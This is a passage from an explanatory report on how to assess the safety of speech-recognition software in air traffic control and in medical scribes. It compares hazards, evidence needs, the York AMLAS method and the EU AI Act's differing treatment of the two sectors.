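| The radar label shows the wrong level | The controller; monitoring software | Seconds, or minutes if only the aircraft's path reveals it | Wrong levels per flight hour; the share that controllers correct in light and heavy traffic |
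| A pilot calls and the wrong aircraft lights up | The controller; a pilot who gets no answer | Seconds | Tests with similar callsigns and real pilots' radio audio |
| A command is missing from the label | The controller | Seconds | Controllers' workload when the software misses several commands in a row |
| The output arrives late | The controller | Immediately | Delays measured on the control room's own equipment |

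Almost no entry in the last column of one table could replace an entry in the other. Neither table includes word error rate, although an assessor could use it to reject a very poor product early.

The amount of evidence also differs. Suppose an assessor decided that a wrong level could cause a significant incident, which is allowed at most once per 1,000 flight hours. To be 95% confident that the system meets that limit, the assessor would need about 3,000 flight hours without a wrong level, or 300,000 if the error could cause a major incident. The Vienna simulation covered roughly 170 flight hours.

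No simulation could be long enough for that, so the assessor would have to build up the figure from parts. Suppose the software shows a wrong level once every ten flight hours, controllers overlook half of these, and monitoring software fails to catch one in fifty of the ones they overlook. Per flight hour, the number that nobody catches is

$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.001$$

or one per 1,000 flight hours. (All three figures are invented.) The assessor would have to measure the monitoring software on the errors that controllers actually overlook, which may also be harder for the software to detect.

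A clinic could learn a lot from about 300 consultations, but finding out what people really said is harder, especially if the clinic deletes its recordings.

### A common method

Assessors in both sectors would list hazards, judge how bad each one is and collect evidence about the safeguards. A single method would therefore largely serve both.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offer such a method. The team, based at the University of York, designed it for fields as different as healthcare, driving and manufacturing. It helps developers write a safety case for a machine-learning component, and it has six stages:

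1. Define what the component does within the larger system.
2. Turn the system's hazards into safety requirements for the component.
3. Show that the training and test data suit those requirements.
4. Train the model and record the choices made along the way.
5. Test the model against the requirements.
6. Check that it still meets them once it is part of the larger system.

The two sectors' assessments would start to differ at the second stage, when the requirements are set. In a clinic, because a false allergy is dangerous, one requirement might be that the software never records an allergy when the patient's answer is inaudible. In a control room, the requirement might be a maximum rate of wrong flight levels at a given amount of radio noise. The data, tests and results would then have to match those requirements.

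*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows how much evidence this takes. It applies the York method to one machine-learning component of a car's pedestrian emergency braking system. The process produces 34 documents or other pieces of safety evidence, and the developers build the component and its safety case in the context of the larger system.

A hospital and a control room could use the same 34 headings. A supplier could also reuse some of the content, such as the description of the model and its original training data, but would have to write new requirements and test the model on new recordings.

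A shared management standard would help even less with the evidence. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible and how it reviews risks. A company could follow the standard and still sell a recogniser that confuses two drug names.

Some clinicians already want medicine to learn from aviation. Grimes and Oskrochi, in *The NHS’s digital blind spot*, argue that aviation became safer through rigorous systems, mandatory training and properly funded safety work, and that AI scribes and other digital health tools deserve the same commitment. (Both offer compliance services through a consultancy that Grimes founded, so they would benefit if the NHS took this advice.)

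A clinic can copy aviation's practice of listing hazards and testing the safeguards against each one, but differences between the two settings are a good reason not to copy the particular safeguards. Controllers use a small set of standard phrases, and software can compare a command with the flight plan and then with what the aircraft does. A patient can say anything in any order, and usually nothing happens soon afterwards to show that the note is wrong.

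A lack of money and staff is a bigger obstacle. Grimes and Oskrochi point out that hospitals usually have IT departments and governance structures, while general practices and social care providers often don't. A practice with two doctors can't repeat what the SESAR team did. The supplier would have to do most of the work, but Grimes and Oskrochi complain that manufacturers provide minimal documentation and leave their customers to figure out the rest.

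### Newer models, cost and clerical work

Newer models may shrink the differences in error rates between sectors. If one recogniser handled drug names, callsigns and every accent equally well, error rates would be a much weaker reason to assess each sector separately. But the sectors would still differ in their safeguards and in the time available to catch errors, and people may check the output less carefully as the software improves.

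In the earlier example, a practice's scribe gets a drug name wrong in 24 drafts a year, and clinicians catch three-quarters of the errors, leaving six. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors, but clinicians relax and catch only a quarter of them, 1.8 a year remain. The new model is still clearly safer, but it reduces uncaught errors by a factor of about three instead of ten.

A model could eventually become accurate enough to be safe even if nobody checked its output. But to show this, the supplier would still have to count its errors on recordings from each sector.

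Cost is a more practical objection. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, reports that an official evaluation concluded that the EU's medical device rules had caused unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. Delay can also be dangerous when the new tool works better than current practice, as speech recognition did in keeping radar labels accurate in Vienna.

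These are reasons to make assessments cheaper, and reusing the method and the supplier's documents would help. Some of the new evidence is also quite cheap. At the price Fox and colleagues paid in their audit of three scribes, having AI models check 300 notes would cost less than $300. Recordings and clinicians' time would add to this, but a supplier that sells to thousands of clinics should be able to afford the total. Full assessments could be kept for uses where an unnoticed error could seriously injure someone.

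Clerical errors can hurt people, which weakens the last objection, that a transcript is clerical. The MHRA takes a similar view of scribes that only summarise, and it may be right about which law applies to them. But Grimes and Oskrochi mention a failure of England's breast screening system that affected 122,000 women, and coding errors in a heart-disease risk calculator that affected 270,000 people. Neither case involved speech recognition, but both show that a fault in routine data handling can affect many people.

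European law requires a safety assessment for software that fills in radar labels, even though that work is also clerical. A government can require the same for scribe software without classifying paperwork as medical care, as the NHS safety standards already do in England.

### How the EU AI Act treats the two sectors

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight, but applies them differently to medicine and aviation.

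The requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in medical devices, so device makers must follow them as well as device law. For civil aviation, the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI, without interfering with the sector's existing authorities and approval procedures. Aviation suppliers should therefore eventually find most of what they need in the aviation rules.

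In December 2025 the European Commission proposed treating medical devices more like aviation. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, most of the AI Act would have stopped applying to them directly, and the Commission would have taken the Act's requirements into account when writing further device rules. The European Parliament supported a similar change in March 2026 (IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*). But in May, negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to make the change for machinery but not for medical devices.

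Device makers were disappointed. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) explains that the industry body had wanted "a single, sector-specific compliance pathway". It objected to overlapping obligations under two laws, as it repeated in June (MedTech Europe, 2026), and was not asking for one assessment to cover every sector.

The European Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), offers device makers some relief. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the AI Act's duties it can limit because device law already gives equal or better protection. This is sensible because a company could use the same evidence for both laws when they protect patients from the same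 danger. The high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

Some scribes will fall outside these rules. Under this route, the Act treats AI as high-risk only if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by one of the listed laws and needs an outside assessment. A scribe that is not a medical device does not qualify, however dangerous its errors are. A scribe that suggests treatments probably would, because EU law puts such software in a class that needs outside certification.

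The 2026 amendments also changed the definition of a safety component, which matters more for air traffic control. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to the regulation's preamble, software intended only for user assistance, convenience or automation has no safety function.

A readback checker exists to prevent accidents, so it should count as a safety component. The case is less clear for software that fills in radar labels. It would count if its failure endangered people, even if its maker called it user assistance. The maker could argue that failure poses no such danger by citing the SESAR workshop, which gave wrong commands the lowest severity rating. An assessor who rated wrong altitudes separately might disagree, so which rules apply could depend on how severity is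 rated.

The arrangement for medical devices may change again, because the wider reform of device law is still going through Parliament. Its health committee kept most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

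### Clinics, operating theatres and emergency calls

The reasons for assessing medicine and aviation separately also apply within medicine. Two parts of a hospital can differ in vocabulary, noise, available time and safeguards as much as a hospital and a control room do.

The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* describes a review of 27 articles on AI scribes. The researchers call for more work on how scribes perform in specific settings, particularly when a country uses tools built for a different health system. They also found that scribes can miss facial expressions and gestures. This may matter little in a telephone appointment, where the clinician can't see them either, but in a physiotherapy appointment, a scribe could miss a patient's answer if the patient points to where it hurts.

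In an operating theatre, masks muffle speech, equipment makes noise and several people may talk at once. The surgeon can't easily stop to correct errors on a screen. If the software only drafts a report for the surgeon to sign afterwards, the main safeguard is the surgeon's check before signing, much as in a clinic. But if it shows drug doses or blood loss on a live display, staff may act on an error within seconds.

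Emergency calls are closer to air traffic control, because there is no time to wait for someone to sign off the transcript. The caller may be panicking on a poor phone line, and a wrong house number could send an ambulance to the wrong address. But the call-taker can read the address back from the screen, and the caller can correct it. This would catch a software error that a pilot's readback might not, because the call-taker is reading what the software wrote.

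All three uses probably need their own evidence, but assessing every room from scratch would be wasteful. An assessor could compare each new setting with one that has already passed and test whatever differs. For a second general practice with the same scribe and similar appointments, the assessor might need to check only a sample of notes from its own doctors and patients, including those with accents that were rare in the earlier tests. For a live display in an operating theatre, the assessor would need a new list of hazards and new recordings.

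Aviation regulators are making similar distinctions within their sector. EASA's planned second proposal on AI may include separate requirements for aerodromes, according to Ryan. A recogniser for Frankfurt's apron controllers and one for controllers handling aircraft at cruising altitude could then share the general requirements. But assessors would need to test the Frankfurt recogniser with taxiway names and ground traffic, and the other with flight levels and distant, noisy radios.
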